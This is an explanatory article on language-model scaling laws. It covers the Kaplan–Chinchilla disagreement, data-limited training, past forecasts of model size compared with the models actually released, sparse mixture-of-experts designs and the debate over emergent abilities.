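The values below show what the exchange should achieve according to the fitted formula. They use the formula's constants as listed in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024).

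| Model | Floor | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.69 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.97 |
| Chinchilla | 1.69 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 1.92 |

Cutting the model to a quarter of its size raises the loss by about 0.03 nats, while training on the extra text lowers it by about 0.08. Gopher was already so large that its limited size added little to its loss.

Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile. It also answered 67.6 percent of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on the text-prediction results, because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text and so was more likely to have seen the test passages. The models also differed in other ways, including Chinchilla's newer optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters)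 and slightly changed tokenizer. These were the only two comparable runs at that scale, but it is hard to reconcile Kaplan's rule with such consistently better results from a model a quarter of the size.

The two rules give very different advice at 10⁴ PF-days, near the predicted breakdown. Kaplan's rule gives

N = 1.3 × 10⁹ × (10⁴)^0.73 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹² parameters

With 20 tokens per parameter, compute is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N². Since 10⁴ PF-days is 8.64 × 10²³ FLOP, this gives

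N = √(8.64 × 10²³ / 120) ≈ 8.5 × 10¹⁰ parameters

The best model then has about 85 billion parameters and is trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, making it 13 times smaller than under Kaplan's rule. Part of the gap arises because Kaplan defines compute as a minimum. If the run actually uses 10⁴ PF-days, Kaplan's rule gives about 650 billion parameters, still nearly eight times as many.

Under Kaplan's rule, a trillion parameters is the best model size at a minimum compute of about 9,000 PF-days. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of that size should be trained on 21 trillion tokens, using 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 1.5 million PF-days. This is 221 times Gopher's compute. They concluded that a trillion-parameter model was unlikely to be the best choice for budgets below about 10²⁶ FLOP. Their analysis covered dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

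Twenty tokens per parameter is the best ratio only if the goal is to minimize training loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. Over-training uses a higher ratio to produce a model that takes less compute to run.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues thought that the learning-rate schedule had contributed to Kaplan's steep exponent. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for all its models, so a run that they judged partway through still had a high learning rate and a worse loss than a run planned for that length. This could make short training on little text look less effective than it was.

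Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation by reproducing Kaplan's result and then correcting one part of the setup at a time. They analyzed more than 900 training runs, using models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. At each step they refitted the rule for size and extrapolated it to Chinchilla's budget of 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP. These are their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text:

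| Setup | Exponent for size | Best size at Chinchilla's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's original | 0.835 | 3 trillion |
| Counting the last layer's compute | 0.706 | 787 billion |
| Shorter warmup | 0.602 | 292 billion |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 183 billion |
| Optimizer tuned for each size, without decay | 0.497 | 77 billion |

The first row uses Kaplan's raw exponent of 0.88, before the team adjusted for batch size. The adjusted rule, with an exponent of 0.73, gives about 800 billion parameters at this budget.

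The last layer turns a network's internal numbers into probabilities for the next token. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of their compute count, which understated the compute by roughly 10 percent for the larger models in Porian's set and 90 percent for the smallest. Because the undercount was largest for the smallest models, size appeared to grow faster than it did.

Kaplan raised the learning rate over a warmup of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. For some small models, this was longer than the ideal training run. These models did well only if they trained past the warmup, so at small budgets the best choice appeared to be a very small model trained on a lot of text. This constraint disappeared at larger budgets, so the apparent best size grew faster than it would have otherwise. Kaplan's large batches also left small models with only a few hundred updates.

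Hoffmann and colleagues had considered it important to match the learning rate decay to each run, but this remedy changed the exponent only from 0.602 to 0.571. The final setup had no decay and still agreed closely with Chinchilla. Porian and colleagues concluded that careful decay is not essential to the result, although it does lower the loss.

Pearce and Song reached a similar explanation mostly by algebra. They began with Chinchilla's formula and worked out what Kaplan's team would have seen by leaving out the embeddings. Their approximation for the total number of parameters is

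N_total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N excludes the embeddings. A model with 1 million other parameters has almost 5 million in its embeddings, while at 1.5 billion the embeddings add only about 4 percent. The relationship between compute and the best value of N is therefore curved at small sizes, but a straight line on logarithmic axes can still fit a section of it fairly well. Pearce and Song simulated 20 models across Kaplan's range and fitted such a line. The exponent came out between 0.74 and 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73, even though the formula behind the simulation had an exponent near 0.5.

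They then trained five tiny models, with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74. Different learning-rate schemes made less difference. The researchers in 2020 could therefore have drawn roughly the right conclusion from small models if they had counted the embeddings. Leaving them out made the relation between size and loss tidier but distorted the relation between compute and size.

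The same team repeated the work on other kinds of data and did not discover the problem. Henighan and colleagues found exponents of around 0.7 for images, video and mathematics as well as text, and concluded that the language result generalized. They used much of the same method, so their experiments could repeat the same mistakes.

### Why the loss forecast survived

In the Chinchilla study, loss still falls smoothly, and a formula with a nonzero minimum loss fits it well. The recommended model size changed by a factor of about ten because it depends on a feature of the data that is much harder to measure.

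For a fixed compute budget, loss changes little with model size near the best size. Chinchilla's fitted formula puts the best size for that model's budget at about 41 billion parameters, but the predicted loss there is only 0.003 nats lower than at 70 billion, while retraining a model changes its loss by about 0.02 nats. Kaplan and colleagues had similarly found that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needed at most 20 percent more compute to reach the same loss. A formula can therefore predict loss very accurately and still give a poor estimate of the best size.

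Small changes in the fit greatly change the recommended model size. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, reanalyzed Chinchilla's data and corrected what they considered minor errors in the third method. According to Pearce and Song, this raised the exponent for model size from 0.46 to 0.51. At 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the best size is about 470 billion parameters with the original constants and 1.15 trillion with the corrected ones.

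Large mistakes about model size do matter. If a developer used 10⁴ PF-days to train a 1.1-trillion-parameter model, the compute would cover only about 130 billion tokens. Chinchilla's formula predicts a loss of 2.00 nats for that model and 1.91 for the 85-billion-parameter model. The difference is only 5 percent of the loss, but a model with a better balance of parameters and tokens could reach 2.00 nats with less than a tenth of the compute. The exact penalty is uncertain because Hoffmann and colleagues tested nothing close to a model with so many parameters and so few tokens.

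The best ratio of tokens to parameters is still unsettled. Videau and colleagues found that their modified formula and the Chinchilla formula give ratios that differ by up to a factor of 100 at the compute of the largest current models. In their data, the modified formula followed the measured optimum more closely. Li and colleagues also discuss earlier studies that reached conflicting conclusions about the ratio.

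Kaplan's prediction that loss would keep falling held up well, but the claim that a trillion parameters would soon be the efficient size for a dense model came from errors in the smallest training runs. Correcting those errors raised the budget at which that size becomes efficient more than a hundredfold.

### When the text runs out

Chinchilla's rule assumes that developers can always find new text. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate that training sets would match the total stock of public human-written text in 2026. Once the amount of text is fixed, the rule's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter also fixes the size of the model. A dataset of 5 trillion tokens calls for 250 billion parameters, however much compute is available. Any further compute has to go into repeated passes over the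 text, called epochs, or into more parameters than the rule recommends.

Researchers have disagreed about whether it is better to repeat data or train a larger model. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for overfitting to Chinchilla's formula and found that, beyond a point, repetition does harm and compute is better used on a larger model. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, fitted a different formula in which the best model size levels off, because the overfitting from extra capacity eventually outweighs the benefit.

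Whether the predicted breakdown occurs depends partly on weight decay, a training setting that limits overfitting by pulling parameters toward zero. *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) found that the best weight decay for fixed data was 30 times the usual value. With this adjustment, loss fell steadily as a power law in the number of parameters, whereas models trained with the usual recipes overfitted.

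Baron and colleagues combined stronger weight decay with ensembling, which averages the outputs of several separately trained models. They fitted their law to models with 30 million to 398 million parameters, trained on 25 million to 400 million tokens, mostly for 2 to 64 epochs. They then tested a recipe based on the law on 100 million tokens, with up to 12 times the compute used in the fit. A recipe based on the earlier work by Lovelace and colleagues reached its lowest loss, 3.35 nats, at 10¹⁹ FLOP and got worse with more compute. The new recipe reached 3.27 nats at that budget and less than 3.20 at 10²⁰ FLOP.

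In November 2026 the research company Q Labs, where several of these researchers work, published a more ambitious extrapolation. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) applied the law to 5 trillion tokens and 10²⁹ FLOP. The recommended number of parameters was roughly 1.75 quadrillion, about 7,000 times what Chinchilla's rule gives, and it kept growing with compute.

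That total covers every model in the ensemble. In the underlying study, when ensembling is allowed, the best size of a single model and the best number of epochs grow quickly at first and then approach fixed values, and further compute goes into more models. This is closer to Bryant and Liu's result than the headline suggests.

The forecast also extrapolates far beyond its evidence. The predicted breakdown is at 12,500 times as much text as the largest dataset in the fit and about ten billion times as much compute as the largest fitted runs, while the test of the full recipe covered a factor of 12. Kaplan's advice on model size proved wrong over a much shorter extrapolation.

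## Forecasts of model size and the models that were built

Scaling laws contain no dates, so they cannot by themselves predict how large models will be in a particular year. In 2020 and 2021, several forecasters based such predictions on the recent growth of the largest models.

OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters in 2018, and GPT-3 had 175 billion two years later, about 1,500 times as many. If the next two years had brought the same increase, the largest model of 2022 would have had

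175 billion × 1,496 ≈ 262 trillion parameters

The models that followed were far smaller than forecast. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had about 1.8 trillion parameters, according to *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024). In July 2026 the largest open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, had 2.8 trillion.

### Dated forecasts from 2020 and 2021

In July 2020 Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, argued that AI was in an "overhang", a period in which companies could already build much more powerful systems but had not realized it. Slashdot's *Are We in an AI Overhang?* quotes his central claim that GPT-3 was "the trigger for 100x-larger projects at Google and Facebook", with timelines measured in months.

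Jones's argument was mostly about money. Jones estimated that GPT-3 cost about $5 million in compute and perhaps $10 million in labor. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital equipment, so any of them could afford to spend $1 billion on a model 100 times larger.

Jones also considered possible obstacles. Kaplan had predicted that the scaling laws would break down near 10⁴ PF-days, long before the money would run out, but Jones suspected a misunderstanding. A model 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 would need about 10 trillion tokens of text, which seemed obtainable. Its output would cost about $2 a page, compared with 0.2 cents for GPT-3, but Jones doubted that the price would stop anyone.

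Nine months later, a reader pointed out that no publicized project had used anything close to 100 times GPT-3's compute. Jones agreed, called the post "pretty 'shrill'" and regretted not having made more concrete predictions. Jones still saw a substantial chance of a tenfold increase within 18 months, but thought a hundredfold increase very unlikely. Jones thought the main error was assuming that other people had been about as impressed by GPT-3 as Jones was. The companies had the money, but convincing them to spend it was much harder than Jones had expected.

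"100 times larger" is also ambiguous. If it means 100 times GPT-3's compute, the best model size under Kaplan's rule would be about 29 times GPT-3's, or 5 trillion parameters. With 20 training tokens per parameter, the same compute would suit a model with about 510 billion parameters.

In 2020 one participant in an online forum described a middle scenario in which Microsoft released a trillion-parameter model that year, other companies followed in 2021 and 2022, and the first model with 100 trillion parameters appeared in 2024. A reply estimated that training the 100-trillion-parameter model would take about 4 million PF-days, or roughly 1,000 times GPT-3's compute. Fugaku, then the world's fastest supercomputer, would have needed about 6,000 days.

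Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a bolder forecast in a keynote speech on April 12, 2021. According to Rev's *NVIDIA GTC 2021 Keynote Event with CEO Jensen Huang Transcript April 12* (2021), he said that model sizes were doubling every two and a half months. He expected multi-trillion-parameter models by 2022 and models with more than 100 trillion parameters by 2023. Nvidia's slides plot seven language models on a logarithmic axis that extends to 1,000 trillion.

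The smallest of the seven, ELMo, had 94 million parameters. Growth from ELMo to GPT-3 took about 10.9 doublings in a little over two years, which matches Huang's figure. But he also compared GPT-3 with a 65-million-parameter Google model from three years earlier, which gives a doubling every 3.2 months. At either rate, models would have reached 100 trillion parameters before the end of 2022, so his forecast implied some slowing.

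The speech also contained a reason to doubt the forecast. Huang said that a trillion-parameter model would take three to four months to train on Nvidia's Selene, the fifth-fastest supercomputer in the world. With the same amount of text, a model 100 times larger would take 25 to 33 years on Selene, or would need 100 such machines to finish in three to four months. Selene was made up of four SuperPODs, which Nvidia was selling for up to $60 million each, so 100 Selenes would have cost as much as $24 billion. Faster chips would have lowered that cost by 2023, though training on more text would have raised it. Nvidia sells this equipment, so it had a commercial interest in people expecting enormous models.

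Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about the future of AI, expected much slower growth. In a scenario published in 2021, he wrote that the largest models of 2023 would have about half a trillion parameters and handle images as well as text. A reader objected that this implied a sharp slowdown and mentioned a rumor that GPT-4 might have 32 trillion parameters. Kokotajlo replied that he did expect dense models to grow much more slowly and that a dense model of that size by 2023 would surprise him.

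### The sizes of the models

Companies have become less open about model size, so the figures below are not equally reliable. "Disclosed" means the developer stated the number, "reported" means it circulates without the developer's confirmation, and "estimated" means an outsider inferred it. Active parameters are the parameters a model uses to process a single token.

| Year | Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Basis |
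|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | GPT-1 | 117 million | All | Disclosed |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | All | Disclosed |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 billion | All | Disclosed |
| 2021 | Google's Switch Transformer | 1.6 trillion | A small share | Disclosed |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 1.8 trillion | Unknown | Reported |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 200 billion | Unknown | Estimated |
| 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 400 billion | Unknown | Estimated |
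| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | All | Disclosed |
| 2025 | Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | Disclosed |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | Disclosed |
| 2026 | Grok V9-Medium | 1.5 trillion | Unknown | Disclosed |
| 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Disclosed |
| 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | Disclosed |

Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated that the leading models had shrunk to about a tenth of GPT-4's size by 2024. Erdil also estimated that the largest models would have been about four times GPT-4's size by then if growth had continued at the pace between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

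Erdil inferred the sizes from speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million tokens of output. GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier model, ran at no more than about 55 tokens per second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil modeled the cost of running such systems on Nvidia's H200 chips and estimated that GPT-4o was about an eighth the size of GPT-4, but warned that this could easily be off by a factor of two. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower than GPT-4o, at about 60 tokens per second, and cost $15, which suggested that it was larger than GPT-4o.

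Price and speed can be a poor guide to a model's size. Kimi K3, a more recent model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also costs $15 per million output tokens, according to its launch announcement (Kimi, 2026), and runs at about 62 tokens per second. Assuming from its price and speed that it is the same size as Claude 3.5 Sonnet would give an estimate of 400 billion parameters, a seventh of the real number. Newer chips and different profit margins probably explain part of the gap. The rest may come from sparse design, because a model's speed depends heavily on its active parameters.

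Besides these estimates, Erdil cited the best open-weight models of late 2024 as evidence that models had shrunk. These were Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3 70B, with 70 billion. Both were smaller than GPT-3 but beat the original GPT-4 on a combined index of benchmarks.

Growth then resumed, at least among models with public sizes. Kimi K2 dates from mid-2025, according to AgentWiki's *Moonshot AI Kimi K2*, and *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model almost three times as large. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the size of V4-Pro. Business Standard's *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals* (2026) reports that LongCat-2.0, from the Chinese company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion parameters, and that the startup MiniMax was working on a model with 2.7 trillion.

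The trend extended beyond China. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reported that Elon Musk's company xAI had finished training Grok V9-Medium, about three times the size of the model it then offered to users. According to Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026), the French company Mistral built Large 4 in roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia GPUs. Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026) reported that anyone could download it by late October.

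### Why the growth stopped

The 262-trillion-parameter model would have been impossible to pay for. Under Kaplan's rule, training it would take about 18 million PF-days, or 5,000 times GPT-3's compute. At Jones's price of $5 million for GPT-3, that would cost about $25 billion.

At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the model would need 5.2 quadrillion tokens, about 160 times the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. Training would take 26 million times GPT-3's compute. At GPT-3's price per unit of compute, it would cost $130 trillion, more than the world economy produced in 2022.

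Model size could grow 1,500-fold between 2018 and 2020 partly because spending started so low. Gwern argued in 2021 that GPT-3 had reached the limit of what a small industrial research budget could buy, and that no company with enough money believed in scaling strongly enough to go much further. The supply of chips would soon have been a constraint too. Jones estimated that GPT-3 took about 500 GPU-years, and that the chips for it were worth about 1 percent of Nvidia's quarterly data center sales. A few companies attempting projects 100 times larger could have bought up the entire supply.

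By the time companies were willing to spend more, they had reasons to spend it on things other than larger models. The reasons Erdil gives include the shift from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's and the cost of running models. A developer trains a model once but pays to run it every time someone uses it, and demand grew very quickly after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. That made over-training attractive. For example, Meta's Llama 3 70B used much more training compute than Llama 2 70B with no increase in size.

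Developers also used distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Erdil thought that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably distilled from larger models.

Reasoning models added to the pressure, because speed and cost per token matter far more if a model writes ten tokens of hidden reasoning for each token the user sees. Jones had considered running costs in 2020 and dismissed them, but the estimate of $2 a page left out the enormous number of pages and the hidden text behind each one.

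Developers also used some compute to produce training text. When a developer uses models to write and select training data, total compute can rise while the new model's size and number of training tokens stay the same.

None of this ruled out much larger models. Erdil calculated that 2024 hardware could probably run a 100-trillion-parameter model at 10 to 20 tokens per second, for about $3,000 per million output tokens. But that is close to the cost of hiring a person for the same work, and Erdil guessed that most customers would do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reasoned for longer.

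Erdil also expected models to stop shrinking, because developers could switch to Chinchilla's rule only once, demand was unlikely to jump so suddenly again, and very small models are limited in what they can do. Larger models should also make better use of long reasoning, since small ones may lose track of their reasoning or miss the patterns needed for harder problems.

### What a trillion parameters means in a sparse model

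All the models in the table with more than a trillion parameters and a published design are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. In the usual design, called a mixture of experts, some layers contain many parallel subnetworks called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. Other parts of the network, such as the attention layers that relate tokens to one another, process every token.

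*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the example of Mixtral 8x7B, an earlier Mistral model that has eight experts per layer and uses two of them for each token. It has 47 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. The six idle experts account for the other 34 billion, or about 5.7 billion each, which leaves less than 2 billion for the shared parts.

The newer models are much sparser. Kimi K3 effectively uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, and about 3.7 percent of its parameters are active, compared with 3.1 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Both have fewer active parameters than GPT-3, which used all 175 billion for every token.

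The two ways of counting give very different estimates of training compute, because each token requires about six operations per active parameter. For V4-Pro this gives

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

Training V4-Pro took about 31 times as much compute as training GPT-3. Training a dense model with 1.6 trillion parameters on the same text would have taken 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations, 33 times as many as V4-Pro. V4-Pro took about a thirteenth of the compute that Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended for a dense model with a trillion parameters, although V4-Pro is larger and was trained on more text.

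Sparse design let companies build trillion-parameter models when they could not have trained a dense model of that size well. Mistral used 4,000 GPUs for two months, or about 670 GPU-years. That is not much more than Jones's estimate for GPT-3, although each of Mistral's GPUs was far more powerful.

The memory required still depends on the total number of parameters, because the model may use any expert for the next token. Moonshot stores most of K3's parameters in a format that takes about four bits each, so the full 2.8 trillion take up roughly 1.4 terabytes. The company recommends running the model on 64 or more linked processors.

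It is less clear whether the total or active parameter count better indicates what a model can do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says that how much knowledge a model can store depends on its total parameters, and that Mixtral matches the quality of Llama 2 70B, a dense model with more than five times Mixtral's active parameters.

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) makes a narrower comparison between two sparse models and dense ones from the same family. It uses probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal numbers, to tell whether a statement is true. Probes on each sparse model performed like those on a dense model somewhat smaller than its total size, but closer to that size than to its active size on a logarithmic scale. Two models are little evidence, and probe performance reflects only one aspect of what a model has learned.

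Even two sparse models from the same company can be hard to compare by size. In September 2026 DeepSeek introduced V4.1-Flash, with 552 billion parameters, of which 8 or 16 billion are active. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the base model's general knowledge is comparable to that of V4-Pro, which has almost three times as many parameters, and that its reasoning and coding scores are often close or better. V4.1-Flash scored lower on a test of long documents, 45.2 against 51.5. The newer model was also trained on more varied data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

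### Which forecasts came true

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Jones: projects 100 times larger than GPT-3 within months | Did not happen, as Jones acknowledged nine months later |
| Forum participant: a trillion parameters in 2020, from Microsoft | Happened in 2021, from Google, with a sparse model |
| Huang: multi-trillion-parameter models by 2022 | GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion in 2023; Kimi K3 reached 2.8 trillion in 2026 |
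| Huang: more than 100 trillion by 2023 | Far too high |
| Forum participant: 100 trillion in 2024 | Far too high |
| Kokotajlo: the largest models of 2023 have about half a trillion | About right for dense models, too low if GPT-4's reported size is correct |

The forecast of a trillion parameters was the most accurate, missing by a year at most. The forum participant was also right that several companies would build such models, though this took longer than expected. Google had a trillion-parameter model in 2021, but the first widely used one was probably GPT-4 in 2023. Open-weight models of that size became common only in 2025 and 2026.

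If the forecast meant dense models, no model in the table with a published design fulfills it. Kaplan's formulas describe dense networks. Someone who relied on them in 2020 to predict trillion-parameter models got the number right, but developers reached it with sparse models, which the formulas did not cover. In 2022, Gwern still considered sparse models a distraction.

One forum commenter concluded in 2021 that Huang must have meant sparse models, or systems like Facebook's recommendation model, which had 12 trillion parameters and relied heavily on lookup tables. Counting such systems would make the multi-trillion forecast true before its deadline, but 12 trillion is only about an eighth of Huang's larger figure, 100 trillion.

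Kokotajlo's forecast holds up well for dense models. Google's PaLM-E, from 2023, has just over half a trillion parameters and handles both images and text. He was also the only one of these forecasters to predict a marked slowdown, although one data point is not enough to show that his method was better.

Erdil's own forecasts from December 2024 are harder to score. The first was an 80 percent chance that most models of the next generation, due in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. This can't be checked, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their leading models. Kimi K2 was smaller than GPT-4's reported size, and the Grok model that xAI was offering in June 2026 had only about 500 billion parameters. The second was a 60 percent chance that the largest models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after that generation's release.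 That period runs until about 2028, and Kimi K3 is only 1.6 times GPT-4's reported size.

Some people still expect a 100-trillion-parameter model. Around 2022 a forum commenter wrote that people who trained large models were very confident of seeing one before the end of the decade. The parameter count of Moonshot's largest model grew 2.7-fold between mid-2025 and July 2026, and the same growth every year would give about 80 trillion parameters by the end of 2029. But that calculation relies on two models from one company, just as the projection of 262 trillion for 2022 relied on two models from OpenAI.

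## From lower loss to new abilities

People use language models to answer questions, translate and write code, but Kaplan's formulas don't cover any of these tasks. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth progress in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability".

Loss can hide such changes because it is an average over every token in the test text, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. If a model learns to add and its loss on those tokens falls from 2 nats to 0.1, its average loss falls by 0.00019 nats. That is about a hundredth of the variation between two training runs of the same model with different random starts, so nobody could tell from the average that the model had learned to add.

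It is also unclear how much a given reduction in loss matters. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the distance between a model's loss and the floor might be more meaningful than the loss itself. A fall from 1.80 to 1.75 nats reduces the loss by less than 3 percent, but if the floor is 1.69 nats, it closes almost half of the gap. Estimates of the floor vary so much that it is hard to say which description is more accurate.

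### From compute to loss to accuracy

Researchers usually forecast an ability in two steps. They first use a scaling law to predict the planned model's loss. They then plot the test accuracy of existing models against their loss, fit a curve and read off the accuracy at the predicted loss. The curve is often a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends, because accuracy can't go above 100 percent and rarely stays below the level of guessing.

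Meta used a version of this method for Llama 3, according to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025). Meta related training compute to the model's loss on the correct answers to test questions, then used a sigmoid to convert that loss into accuracy.

Loss is a convenient middle step because it allows researchers to combine different kinds of models. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, cite several studies in which models with the same loss tended to have the same task performance, even if one was larger and another had trained on more text. In the best cases the relationship is simple:

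y = a × e^(c × L) + b

Here y is the score on the task, L is the loss on a validation text, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the data.

A small error in predicted loss can become a larger error in predicted accuracy. Suppose accuracy follows the sigmoid 1 / (1 + e^(10 × (L − 1.9))), where L is the loss in nats. A predicted loss of 1.90 gives a predicted accuracy of 50 percent. If the finished model has a loss of 1.94, its accuracy is 40 percent, so a 2 percent error in the loss becomes a 10-point error in accuracy.

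The second step also needs models that have begun to succeed at the task. If every existing model scores near zero, a curve that rises soon and one that never rises fit the data about equally well.

### A sudden rise from steady progress

A task can seem to go from impossible to easy even when the model improves steadily. Suppose an answer has 50 tokens, all of which must be correct, and the model gets each one right independently with probability p. The chance of a correct answer is then p⁵⁰.

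| Accuracy per token | Loss on these tokens (nats) | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all 50 are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 10 | 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 95% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the number of wrong tokens but leaves the score close to zero, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 adds more than 50 points. The size of the test also matters. On a test with 100 questions, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.90 has about a 60 percent chance of getting every question wrong, so it may look no better than a model at 0.80.

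The steep part of the curve is hard to forecast even for someone who understands all this. A per-token accuracy of 0.97 gives a test score of 22 percent, and 0.98 gives 36 percent, so a one-point error in forecasting per-token accuracy becomes a 14-point error in the score.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases in which performance stayed near random guessing as models grew, then rose sharply. It called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and concluded that such abilities can't be predicted simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

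One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute. Google's LaMDA models improved only at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ FLOP. On MMLU, an exam-like test, models trained with about 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better.

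Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. OpenAI's researchers thought that its architecture or training objective might be the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that could read text in both directions. Google's PaLM later scored well above chance without that change, which a forecast based on the earlier flat scores would not have predicted. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and used about eight times GPT-3's compute.

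*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. As in the table above, the chance of getting a long answer entirely right can rise sharply even when the loss per token falls smoothly.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When only exact answers got credit, accuracy on longer answers jumped sharply with model size. When the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, roughly the number of tokens that must change to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, they also found that even the smallest models got some answers exactly right and did better than chance.

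Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Two of its 39 main scoring methods accounted for over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities. One gives credit only when the output exactly matches the correct answer. The other, for multiple-choice questions, gives credit only when the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option.

Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this explanation. They wrote that exact-match scoring could hide gradual improvement, and found that loss on the correct answers to six BIG-Bench tasks fell while scores stayed near chance. But they thought the explanation was incomplete because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the model only has to choose an option.

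The multiple-choice result counters much of that objection, because multiple-choice scoring also involves a threshold. If there are two options and the probability of the correct one rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the credit goes from 0 to 1. If many questions cross the threshold at about the same model size, the total score jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between a model's probabilities and the correct answer, and the jumps disappeared. They also produced artificial jumps in small image-processing networks by scoring them harshly.

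Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not independent, so p⁵⁰ is only an approximation. Their experiments are still good evidence that gradual progress underlies many sudden jumps. But showing afterward that progress was gradual is much easier than predicting when it will produce correct answers. Wei and colleagues noted that they could not use their loss measurements to predict the scale at which an ability would appear.

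The choice of metric also depends on what someone wants to know. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, points out that exact matching treats an error of one digit as no better than an error of a billion digits. This makes it a bad measure of a small model's progress but a reasonable test of whether anyone can rely on the model's sums, so the jump from 8 to 60 percent is a real improvement for a user.

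Stanford HAI's account of the research has a section headed "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". Arithmetic with a few digits is weak evidence for that prediction. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, disputes even the narrower claim that emergent abilities disappear under other metrics. It also criticizes part of the BIG-Bench analysis for setting a very high threshold for what counts as emergent.

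When an ability appears depends on more than model size. Wei and colleagues found 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion stayed near it, possibly because PaLM had better training data. Another team found that training models to follow written instructions hurt those with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at about 68 billion, but a different team soon got similar behavior from a model with 11 billion. Even a perfect curve for one family of models would not have predicted these differences between families.

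### Early extrapolations

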